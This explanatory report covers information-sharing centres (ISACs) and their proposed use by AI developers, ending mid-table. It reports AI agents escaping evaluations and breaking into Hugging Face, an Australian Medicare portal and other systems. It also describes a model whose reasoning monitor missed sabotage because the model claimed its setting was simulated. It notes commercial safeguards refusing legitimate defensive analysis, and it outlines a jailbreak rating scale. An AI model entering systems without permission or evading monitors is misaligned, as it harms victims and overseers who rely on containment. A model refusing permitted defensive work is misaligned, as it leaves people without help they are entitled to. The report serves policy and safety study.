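# Information-sharing bodies for AI developers: the ISAC model, its AI versions and their governance problems

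## How information sharing and analysis centres work

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a membership organisation through which companies in one industry warn each other, in confidence, about attacks on their systems and weaknesses they have found. A member that detects an attack sends the details to the centre. Analysts there check them, remove whatever would identify the victim, and pass a warning to the other members. ISACs are typically non-profit corporations. Each serves a sector, such as banking, electricity or communications, that the US government counts as critical infrastructure, meaning systems the economy and the state could not function without. The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

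AI developers have begun to build something similar for themselves. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a dedicated "AI-ISAC". IT-ISAC, the centre that already serves the information technology industry, raised an early objection in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Much of the argument over who should run an exchange for AI is about which features of the older centres would carry over.

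### Why rivals warn each other

Attackers reuse their work, so a warning from one victim can protect the next. IT-ISAC's *Membership Brochure* uses this idea to attract members: "The attackers share with each other. The defenders share with us." For example, a gang that has built a fake login page to deceive one bank's staff can aim it at another bank with small changes. The second bank is far better off if it knows the page's address before the first email arrives. The first bank learned the address by being attacked and can pass it on with little effort, and next month the second bank may have a warning to share in return.

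FS-ISAC's annual review describes a few cases in which members used its warnings. Two FS-ISAC reports described North Korean IT workers who obtain jobs by fraud, and one member used the reports to identify a person who had applied for twelve engineering posts at the firm. Another member learned from FS-ISAC about a data breach at an outside company and acted before the online press reported it. These cases show how warnings can help but not how often they do, because FS-ISAC chose them for a document addressed to its own members and gives no count of the warnings that came late or went unread.

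Firms hesitate to share information about attacks because disclosure can embarrass them or do more serious harm. A bank that admits to an intrusion may alarm its customers, invite a lawsuit or a regulator's questions, and show competitors where it is weak. Two security chiefs who trust each other can share such information by phone, but several thousand firms can't rely on personal trust, so they pay an intermediary to receive reports of intrusions and pass on only the useful parts.

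### From a presidential directive to a wider category

The US government called for ISACs in 1998, when President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63) on protecting critical infrastructure, much of which private companies own. The white paper explaining the directive instructed officials to "strongly encourage the creation of a private sector information sharing and analysis center" (Clinton Administration, 1998). Industry would decide the centre's design. The centre could gather and analyse companies' reports, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to industry and to a new warning centre at the FBI. It would also keep baseline statistics and a library of past incidents. Officials suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a partial model of a body with deep technical expertise and no power to regulate or prosecute.

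The white paper describes a single centre, but each industry built its own. FS-ISAC's *FAQs* now present the directive as having called for sector-specific organisations from the start. An annex to the white paper already ordered studies of the liability firms might incur by taking part, legal barriers to sharing, and ways to protect trade secrets.

The financial sector founded FS-ISAC in 1999. In January 2001, after a year of increasing cyberattacks, nineteen technology companies, including Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Intel and AT&T, announced IT-ISAC, as Bekker reported in *IT Industry Consortium Forms to Fight Cyber-Crime* (2001). Its members planned to warn each other first and decide later how much to tell the government, according to InternetNews' *Tech Companies Form Internet Security Center*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the centres also began covering physical threats.

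A centre tied to one sector is of little use to companies that belong to none, or that share a problem across several. The Obama Administration's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) therefore promoted a wider category, the information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO). An ISAO may form around a sector, a region "or any other affinity", including a single emerging threat. It may be for-profit or non-profit, and its members may be public bodies, private firms or both. The order took its definition of an ISAO from a 2002 statute, and added a standards body to write voluntary guidelines for running one and a procedure by which members could qualify for security clearances. According to a White House fact sheet, existing ISACs could count as ISAOs. Later that year, Congress passed the 2015 Act, which protects firms that share certain technical data about attacks.

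A new industry does not have to wait for official recognition as a critical sector, so a few AI companies could call themselves an information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO) now.

### Members, money and staff

FS-ISAC admits banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and other financial firms after vetting them. It sets annual dues by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it judges from criteria such as assets, revenue and the number of clearing customers. Membership has nine tiers. In FS-ISAC's 2025 chart, the lowest tier includes one login to the portal that carries alerts, the second highest includes 100, and the highest includes an unlimited number. US community banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only the notices that FS-ISAC rates as critical to the whole sector, without using the member platforms.

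IT-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* lists annual dues of $25,000 for Gold members, $8,000 for Silver and $3,000 for Bronze, and IT-ISAC still advertised $3,000 as the entry price in 2026. Members who pay more get more access. A Gold member may send fifteen people to the weekly technical meeting, compared with five for a Bronze member, and only the Gold tier has guaranteed seats on the board. IT-ISAC says its community includes more than 600 analysts from member companies.

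Members govern both centres. FS-ISAC's membership elects the members who govern it, according to FS-ISAC's *Who we are*. IT-ISAC's *Special Interest Groups* describes a board of Gold-level companies that meets quarterly and sets strategy, so the firms that pay most have the largest say. IT-ISAC says it takes no government funding. Relying on public money also carries a risk. The MS-ISAC, which the Center for Internet Security runs for US state and local governments, lost its federal funding and began to charge fees. The new arrangement started in 2025, and the MS-ISAC has since passed 5,000 members under it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*.

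Dues pay for analysts and for a watch desk, whose staff monitor incoming reports at all hours and can reach members in an emergency. The MS-ISAC runs an operations centre around the clock. FS-ISAC hands the watch from one time zone to the next, and it opened regional hubs in London and Singapore in 2017. Its analysts work in a Global Intelligence Office, and committees of experts from member firms set a threat level for each of three world regions. In 2025 the level stayed at "Guarded" nearly all year. It rose briefly to "Elevated" in the Americas and in the Europe, Middle East and Africa region because of the hacking group Scattered Spider and the chance that fighting in the Middle East would lead to cyberattacks.

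Members communicate through a secure website. FS-ISAC's site requires a password and a second proof of identity, and it has a library of alerts, a chat service and a feed that members' computers can read directly.

Governments supply much of the intelligence, but the centres limit their access and membership. FS-ISAC posts two liaison staff to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and two to a scheme of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and it has an agreement with Europol, the EU's police agency. It shares a member's information with these partners only with that member's explicit permission. Regulators may not enter the member channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems. Central banks and supervisors have a separate forum, but under FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules*, joining it does not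 make them members of FS-ISAC. IT-ISAC excludes government bodies from membership.

Centres in different sectors share information through the National Council of ISACs, which had 26 members in 2024. IT-ISAC draws on the council and other sources for a tracker that now holds more than 10,000 reports of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

### The path of one incident

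Suppose staff at a mid-sized bank receive emails that seem to come from its payroll supplier and link to a fake login page. The security team notices when one employee's account signs in from an unfamiliar address at three in the morning.

*Detection.* The team closes the account and collects indicators of compromise, which are traces of the attack that others could look for. In this case, they are the fake page's web domain and IP address, a digital fingerprint of the attached file, and the times when each was active. These indicators are less useful without context. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) has a checklist for voluntary submissions about attacks on AI systems, though most of it would apply equally well to an attack on a bank. The checklist covers whether the information is first-hand, whether malice is confirmed or suspected, what part each indicator played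 in the attack, and which repairs are under way.

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* make submission voluntary. A bank can submit a report through the portal, by email or directly to the analysts. FS-ISAC verifies the sender's identity but leaves the name out of the alert unless the sender agrees to include it. An ISAC member can therefore be anonymous to other members, but the centre usually knows who it is. At IT-ISAC, members mark each item "Attributable" or "Anonymous", and unmarked items count as anonymous. For anonymous items, both the member and the centre must make reasonable efforts to remove identifying details. Members can also choose "Trending & Analysis Only", which lets IT-ISAC use the incident in its analysis without circulating the raw report.

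Software extracts the indicators from a member's report and compares them with commercial databases and earlier submissions. The comparison may show, for example, that an insurer reported the same domain last week. An analyst then assesses the submission and prepares the alert. FS-ISAC accepts something a member has read on the internet as a submission only if the member can tie it to events at its own firm. Otherwise, it belongs in the chat service.

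The bank labels the report with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely it may be shared. If the bank gives no label, FS-ISAC treats the report as AMBER.

An alert describes the threat, rates its severity and recommends remedies. FS-ISAC sends it to groups defined by membership tier, region or common interest. It also holds telephone conferences for the worst incidents. In 2025, FS-ISAC introduced "Rapid Response Calls", which take place within hours of an incident's announcement.

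Other banks search their mail logs for the domain, block it, and reset the password of anyone who clicked. Each bank decides for itself whether to take these steps, because the centre has no power to require them.

*Feedback.* A second bank finds the same page at a new address and reports it. The analysts update the alert, and the first bank learns that the attackers are targeting payroll systems across the sector, which it could not have learned from its own logs. Weeks later, either bank may submit what it learned from the incident.

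A voluntary system is weakest at getting members to contribute, since a member could receive warnings for years and send none. The centres use status and mild pressure to encourage sharing. FS-ISAC considers how actively people share when it fills its threat committees, and IT-ISAC has applicants sign a statement committing them to share threat information.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

The protocol works because it is simple. The source of the information chooses a label, recipients obey it, and anyone who wants to share the information further must ask the source. The *Data Handling Policy* of RH-ISAC, the centre for retailers and hotels, sets out these rules. The current version of the protocol has five markings. FS-ISAC's published rules, dated 2022, list four and still use WHITE, the older name for CLEAR. They lack AMBER+STRICT, a tighter form of AMBER that other organisations' guides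 include, such as the Italian energy company Enel's *Traffic Light Protocol*. The table follows FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* for the other four labels.

| Label | When a source uses it | How far a recipient may pass it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Misuse could damage someone's privacy, reputation or operations, so the source names the audience | To nobody beyond the original recipients |
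| AMBER+STRICT | Recipients need support to act, but wider circulation is risky | To colleagues who need to know, within the recipient's own organisation only |
| AMBER | The risk is similar, but outside help may be necessary | To colleagues who need to know and to service providers under a contractual duty of confidence |
| GREEN | The wider community would benefit from knowing | To peers, trusted partners and contractors, but not through public channels |
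| CLEAR (formerly WHITE) | Little or no risk of misuse is foreseeable | To anyone |

Different details of the same incident can have different labels. The bank in the example might mark the fake page's domain GREEN so that suppliers can block it too, and mark the account of how far the intruder got RED so that only a few named analysts can see it.

The colours are not legally binding by themselves, so an ISAC makes them binding by contract. FS-ISAC holds even former members to the restrictions on AMBER and RED material. The financial penalties can be trivial for a large company, though. IT-ISAC's agreement caps what the centre and a member can owe each other for a breach of confidence at twice the member's annual dues, so the cap is $50,000 for a Gold member and $6,000 for a Bronze one. It also limits the duty to protect a confidential item to two years. Members are presumably discreet because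 they will soon need the same colleagues again.

### STIX and TAXII

Members can't act on an alert written in prose until someone reads it. Two open standards remove this delay for simple indicators, where it is unnecessary.

STIX, short for Structured Threat Information Expression, is a format that breaks a report into objects with fixed fields. An indicator object holds a pattern to look for (a connection to a particular domain, say), the date from which the pattern is valid, and a marking that can carry the Traffic Light Protocol colour. Other objects describe malicious software, a group of attackers or a technique, and relationship objects link objects together to show, for example, which domain belongs to which campaign. Because every producer uses the same fields, a bank's security software can read a report from an unfamiliar organisation without anyone retyping it.

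STIX objects are sent using a protocol called TAXII, or Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information. The centre keeps collections of the objects on a server. A member's software logs in over an encrypted web connection, downloads everything added since it last connected, and loads the new patterns into the member's filters and alarms. In the example, the fake payroll page could be on other banks' blocking lists before their analysts had opened the alert.

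Smaller members get less access to automated data. FS-ISAC includes its automated feed in the dues of its upper tiers, sells it as an extra to three tiers below them, and does not offer it to the bottom two. IT-ISAC allows Gold members 1,000 automated queries a day and Bronze members 300.

Speed matters because indicators go stale. An attacker can register a new domain in minutes, and a pattern written for the old domain then matches nothing. A group's habits, such as how it gets in, which tools it prefers and what it looks for once inside, change more slowly. IT-ISAC keeps more than 250 "playbooks" on particular attackers, arranged by the categories of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that the research organisation MITRE maintains. STIX can encode habits as well as domains, but a person usually has to turn the description of a habit into a defence.

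### Sharing, reporting and response

Policy debates often treat the work of an ISAC as interchangeable with two neighbouring activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is an attempt to pull them apart. The Forum is a non-profit that leading AI developers fund, and it runs an information-sharing agreement among them. Its brief compares the three activities on four points:

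| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
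| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The affected company's own teams and the affected parties |

The bank with the fake payroll page might respond, share and report in a single day. It responds by closing the stolen account and shares by sending the page's domain to FS-ISAC. If the losses pass a legal threshold, it also reports the incident to its regulator. The regulator will want to know how many customers were harmed, while other banks want the domain, so the bank sends them different information.

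If the bank's filters had caught every email, nobody would have lost anything and most regimes would not require a report, but the fake page would still be a danger to other banks. The Forum argues that such near misses belong in voluntary channels. If the law required a formal report of every anomaly, the number of reports would obscure the serious cases, and companies would become wary of mentioning early signs to anyone. The Forum also warns against exchanges in which taking part can trigger a duty to report, because members would then limit what they say.

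Reporting laws would bind the companies behind the Forum, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising. But banks, which are far more heavily regulated than AI developers, chose a similar arrangement for themselves. They exclude their regulators when they share information with each other.

In practice the columns of the table overlap. FS-ISAC gives confidential support to members under attack and coordinates across borders during an incident, which is incident response. Reports to a government can also be voluntary. CISA accepts such reports from AI companies, and its staff check them, remove names, add context and pass on the results, much as an ISAC's analysts would.

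### What the model takes for granted

An ISAC plainly suits the banking industry, but it depends on conditions that another industry might not meet.

The most obvious difference is the number of members. Among 5,000 firms, an unsigned report could have come from almost any of them, and some member is likely to meet a new attack early. The Frontier Model Forum began its exchange with six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a group that size, each company that receives an unsigned report has only five possible sources to consider, and the details may well reveal which one sent it.

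Members must also face the same attackers and be vulnerable to the same methods. Banks buy similar software from overlapping suppliers and all hold money that thieves want, so an attack that hits one bank is reasonably likely to hit others. This overlap makes candour worth the risk to each of them. Firms have less reason to share information when they build very different systems, or when one firm's failure mainly benefits its rivals.

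Sharing information about an attack helps only if the attack recurs in a recognisable form. A STIX pattern needs something fixed to match, such as a domain, a file or at least a habit of the attacker. The recipient must also be able to respond to the attack, preferably quickly and without help.

The Forum's agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in AI models, threats from people who try to break into or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. The first two resemble what banks already exchange. Capabilities of concern fit this kind of exchange less well, because they need not involve an intruder, there may be nothing to block, and the developer would be disclosing a fact about its own product.

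## What AI developers would exchange, and what happened without an exchange in 2026

The suggestion that AI developers should copy ISACs goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, which examined how criminals and hostile states might use AI. Their proposal was narrower than today's, covering only research that helps defenders but would do harm if anyone could read it, such as work on finding software flaws automatically. They suggested that a limited set of trusted organisations share this research among themselves, much as ISAC members share news of attacks.

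By 2026 the proposals also covered threats and incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used a workshop and interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank measures for securing AI. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues want dedicated channels because a few private companies develop the most capable models and face state-backed attackers that no single company can handle. They also expect AI to strengthen attacks on other industries, so the channels would have to reach beyond the developers.

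The ranking is the judgement of a small group, and some of the authors have money at stake. Three of the twelve work for Irregular, a company that tests AI models and audits security for developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded it and own shares, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors declare that both firms could profit from recommendations on testing, auditing and overseeing agents. They do not list information sharing among these areas. The research institute RAND had independent reviewers check the method for bias. Irregular also built the test environments behind several of the incidents described below.

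### Six kinds of information

The experts ranked threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons as a single item, but in practice each would go to different people, who could use it differently.

| Kind | What a report might contain | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a developer's systems | Malicious domains, stolen passwords, signs of an attempt to copy a model | Security teams at other developers and at cloud providers |
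| Methods of defeating safeguards | The technique and the models it works on | Developers of those models |
| Harmful or unauthorised behaviour by a model | The task, what the model did, whom it affected | The developer, the victim, and anyone running similar models or tests |
| Near misses | The same details, without the harm | Teams that run similar tests or training |
| Newly found dangerous capabilities | Test results and how much help the model gives | Governments, and developers about to release comparable models |
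| Lessons about safeguards | Which filter or monitor failed, and in what conditions | Any developer, and many of their customers |

Attacks on a developer's systems are ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and the formats banks use to share information about them would suit AI developers too. It is less obvious how to share methods of defeating safeguards, usually called jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Outside researchers find many of these methods, so an exchange open only to developers would still need a way to accept reports from others.

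A developer can observe a model's behaviour only where it has access to the records. For an open-weight model it often has none, because other people run the model on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore calls for reports from all the companies that build on and deploy a model. An exchange among a few leading developers would leave out most of those companies.

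Near misses are too numerous for an ISAC watch desk to write an alert about each one. The Free Press Journal, citing the news site Axios, reported in the autumn that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had acted in ways that independent evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm. Developers also do not agree on which cases count. OpenAI said in September that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that OpenAI had signed an EU code with deadlines for serious incidents, but that a case with no breach and no measurable harm fits none of the code's categories.

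Lessons about safeguards may be the easiest to share. In July an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines, and advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it. This advice revealed nothing useful to competitors, and any company could follow it the same day.

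### Why misbehaviour is harder to share than a software flaw

Security teams have a standard routine for software flaws. Someone finds the flaw and tells the maker, the maker issues a patch, and everyone who runs the affected version installs it. The routine works because the same input usually triggers the same fault and one patch fixes it for every user.

In July, OpenAI had to deal with both a software flaw and a misbehaving model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, agents in a security test had exploited a flaw in another company's software. OpenAI reported the flaw to that company on 6 July, put its own protections in place and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. Repairing the supplier's software did not remove the models' tendency to look for a way around their limits.

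Anthropic studied that tendency after four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems. Researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded incidents and let them continue. One research model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. A warning based only on the original incident would have made that model look safer than it was. In a simulated version of another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Another developer could learn from these rates, but could not add them to a filter as a bank can add a malicious domain.

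Other developers also had no ready-made fix to install. Anthropic searched its training process for the cause of Mythos 5's faulty reasoning and found no single one. Further training reduced the problem on a test, but that remedy works on Anthropic's own models, and a competitor would have to develop and run its own version. Anthropic also tried out monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

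Developers can still share the situation in which a model misbehaved, so that others can test their own models in it. Anthropic built tests from elements of its own incidents and those other companies had disclosed, and it published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for outside researchers. A recipient has to adapt such a test, run it many times and interpret the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaves, which takes far more work than blocking a web address. The test may also cover only cases very similar to the original. Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, warns against treating the incidents disclosed that summer as repeats of a single escape, because the failures behind them differed.

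### The 2026 incidents, date by date

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered computer systems they had no permission to use. Most were taking tests of hacking skill, but the agent that entered an Australian government portal was researching medical spending.

The dates below come largely from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers its first three cases. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) covers Google's, and CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* covers Meta's. The Australian dates are better supported, because Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that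 the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | Anthropic, from August | Anthropic |
| From April | Claude models enter the systems of three more organisations | Anthropic, from 24 July | Anthropic |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | Google, from July | Sabin |
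| About 26 May | OpenAI agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team, at about the same time | OpenAI |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, by 12 August | Information Age |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about a test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shuts it down | OpenAI's incident responders | OpenAI |
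| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face within days, but not whose agents they were | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public | Hugging Face |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face, and announces it the next day | Hugging Face, then the public | OpenAI |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic reviews its tests, finds three incidents, contacts those affected on 27 July and publishes on 30 July | Anthropic, then two of the three victims, then the public | Anthropic |
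| 5 August | Meta discloses that a model hacked another company | The public | CTV News |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency that runs Medicare | Agency staff, from the next day | Information Age |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents after a press report | The public | Sabin |
| 19 September | The Australian prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of the June intrusion | Senior government, nine days after the email | Information Age |

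OpenAI found the Australian intrusion in a retrospective review it began after the Hugging Face breach. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data and used AI to select material for people to examine. He conceded that OpenAI should have told Australia much faster, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*.

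OpenAI eventually emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The agent had retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement.

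Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and criticised the late notice. He also said investigators would examine why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. Days later, OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

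### Which delays an exchange could have shortened

For most of the time between these intrusions and their disclosure, neither the developer nor the victim knew that anything had happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Australian case. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. Better monitoring would address this problem directly.

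Other companies can still help by telling a developer what to look for. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public announcement, citing it as the reason, and had found all three incidents by the following day. Mediafax's *Modelul IA Gemini de la Google a spart trei sisteme externe* reports that Google learned of its own cases when Irregular searched its test results for incidents like those other companies had reported. A confidential warning from OpenAI after its discovery of 5 July might have started these searches more than two weeks sooner, and a warning in late May about eight weeks sooner. Either warning would have come too late to prevent the intrusions of January and April, but the victims could have secured their systems earlier.

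OpenAI would first have had to recognise that it had something to report. It concedes in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of what the agents were doing in early July. An exchange that waits for senior staff to identify a serious incident would probably have received nothing in June, but one that let engineers submit odd observations, as banks' analysts do, might have received the one from May. Developers can also miss incidents when they search for them. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January case, which staff found only while assembling records for an outside investigator.

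A conventional ISAC could also have helped identify the attacker. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If Hugging Face had sent its technical indicators to AI developers when it announced the breach, OpenAI might have recognised its own server up to four days earlier. But Hugging Face would have needed access to an exchange, and it was not among the six companies that began the one at the Frontier Model Forum.

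Several of the developers were already linked through Irregular, as its customers. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular said it notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to Sabin. A formal exchange could hardly have been much quicker between those companies. Developers that were not customers had less information. The Record noted that Irregular's published findings did not give the total number of incidents.

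An exchange might have saved the most time on findings that a company had made but not yet published. On 16 September, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected behaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It had discovered several of the cases on 25 May, almost four months before it made them public, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been irregular and that it had often waited to combine several cases, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported. It now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. It has set no timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify an outside party, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Australian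 intrusion would presumably have counted as a complex case.

A peer exchange would have done little to prevent late notice to victims. OpenAI had recorded the Australian intrusion at least 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, and a warning to Google or Anthropic in the meantime would not have reached the agency. Anthropic contacted victims without an exchange, three days after finding its first incidents. Meta's first announcement did not make clear when the company had detected the activity or when it had told those affected, so a letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for both dates. A centre with reliable emergency contacts might have kept OpenAI's message out of a public inbox, but only if those contacts included government agencies around the world.

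OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the Forum's exchange, whose members may have shared more in private than they have published. But three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives were asking for an explanation in public. OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" but gave no date.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

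Members of an exchange also need to agree on which reports are urgent. Security teams rate software flaws on a standard severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In November 2026 the Forum published the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The draft closely resembles a scale that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, proposed in July.

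The framework gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure its likelihood.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
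| Ease of deployment | An expert must guide the model throughout | A novice can automate the task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Adding the severity and likelihood scores gives an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. For example, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new cannot be rated high just because it is easy to find, and one that restores a model's full abilities cannot get the lowest rating just because it is hard to use.

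Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that recovers much of what a model could do without its safeguards. It scores 2 for capability gain and, because it works for only a few closely related tasks, 1 for scope, which gives a severity of 3. A beginner can use it with almost no effort, so it scores 3 for deployment, but finding it took considerable computing power, so it scores 1 for discovery. Its likelihood is therefore 4, and its total is 7 out of 12. A year later, a freely available model can do the same work for anyone who asks. The jailbreak's capability gain falls to 0, although its other three scores still add up to 5. The ceiling then applies, and the developer would deal with the jailbreak through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

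A score means little without its date, because the baseline of what attackers can already get elsewhere changes over time. Two developers would also have to agree on this baseline before they could agree on a score, and each may know things about its own unreleased models that the other does not. The framework would help an exchange sort only one of the six kinds of information. It has no score for the incidents in the timeline, because none of them involved a user trying to prompt a model into bypassing its safeguards.

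## The case for an exchange run by the leading developers

The companies that build the most capable models are one candidate to run an exchange for AI, since the six members of the Frontier Model Forum already run one.

Supporters of this arrangement point first to the developers' knowledge. A frontier developer can see attacks on its models and failures of its safeguards that outsiders can't, and it employs the people who can fix the flaws. A retailer or an official who learned of a new jailbreak could not retrain the model. The Frontier Model Forum says it began with its own members because they are the companies most directly engaged in building technical solutions.

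The Forum also argues that sharing depends on trust, and that its value falls quickly once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. An engineer might describe a half-understood failure to counterparts at five other companies under a promise of confidentiality, but would probably consult the legal department first if a regulator were on the call. A narrow remit is also meant to help, by connecting teams that work on the same problem. The Forum warns that a vague remit produces reports nobody needs, while important information gets lost because nobody is responsible for receiving it.

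In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director advised a congressional subcommittee to strengthen existing channels, saying that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. The channels he listed include voluntary arrangements between individual developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Officials would still hear about dangerous capabilities through these separate arrangements, but largely when a developer chose to tell them. Meserole said he would not advocate specific policies, but his advice would favour the Forum over the new AI-ISAC that the Trump administration had proposed eleven months earlier.

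The claim that only a few firms hold the knowledge is becoming harder to defend. The Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If so, a danger that the six discover in their newest models will soon concern other companies too.

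### The agreement of March 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Before its members had an information-sharing agreement, the Forum tried out briefings on material they were already publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about them. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on malicious users, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members' lawyers and technical experts spent about a year settling what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed.

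All six companies signed the agreement, which is voluntary and covers information in three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data used to train a model.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A report might name a suspected attacker, describe a method or list technical indicators.
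- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

These definitions don't fit the incidents of 2026 well. The agreement defines a threat as something done to a model, but in those incidents the model was the intruder. A member could perhaps have reported an agent's escape from a test as a flaw in its intended function or as evidence of autonomy, but an engineer deciding whether to send a report would have had to work out that the escape qualified.

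The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
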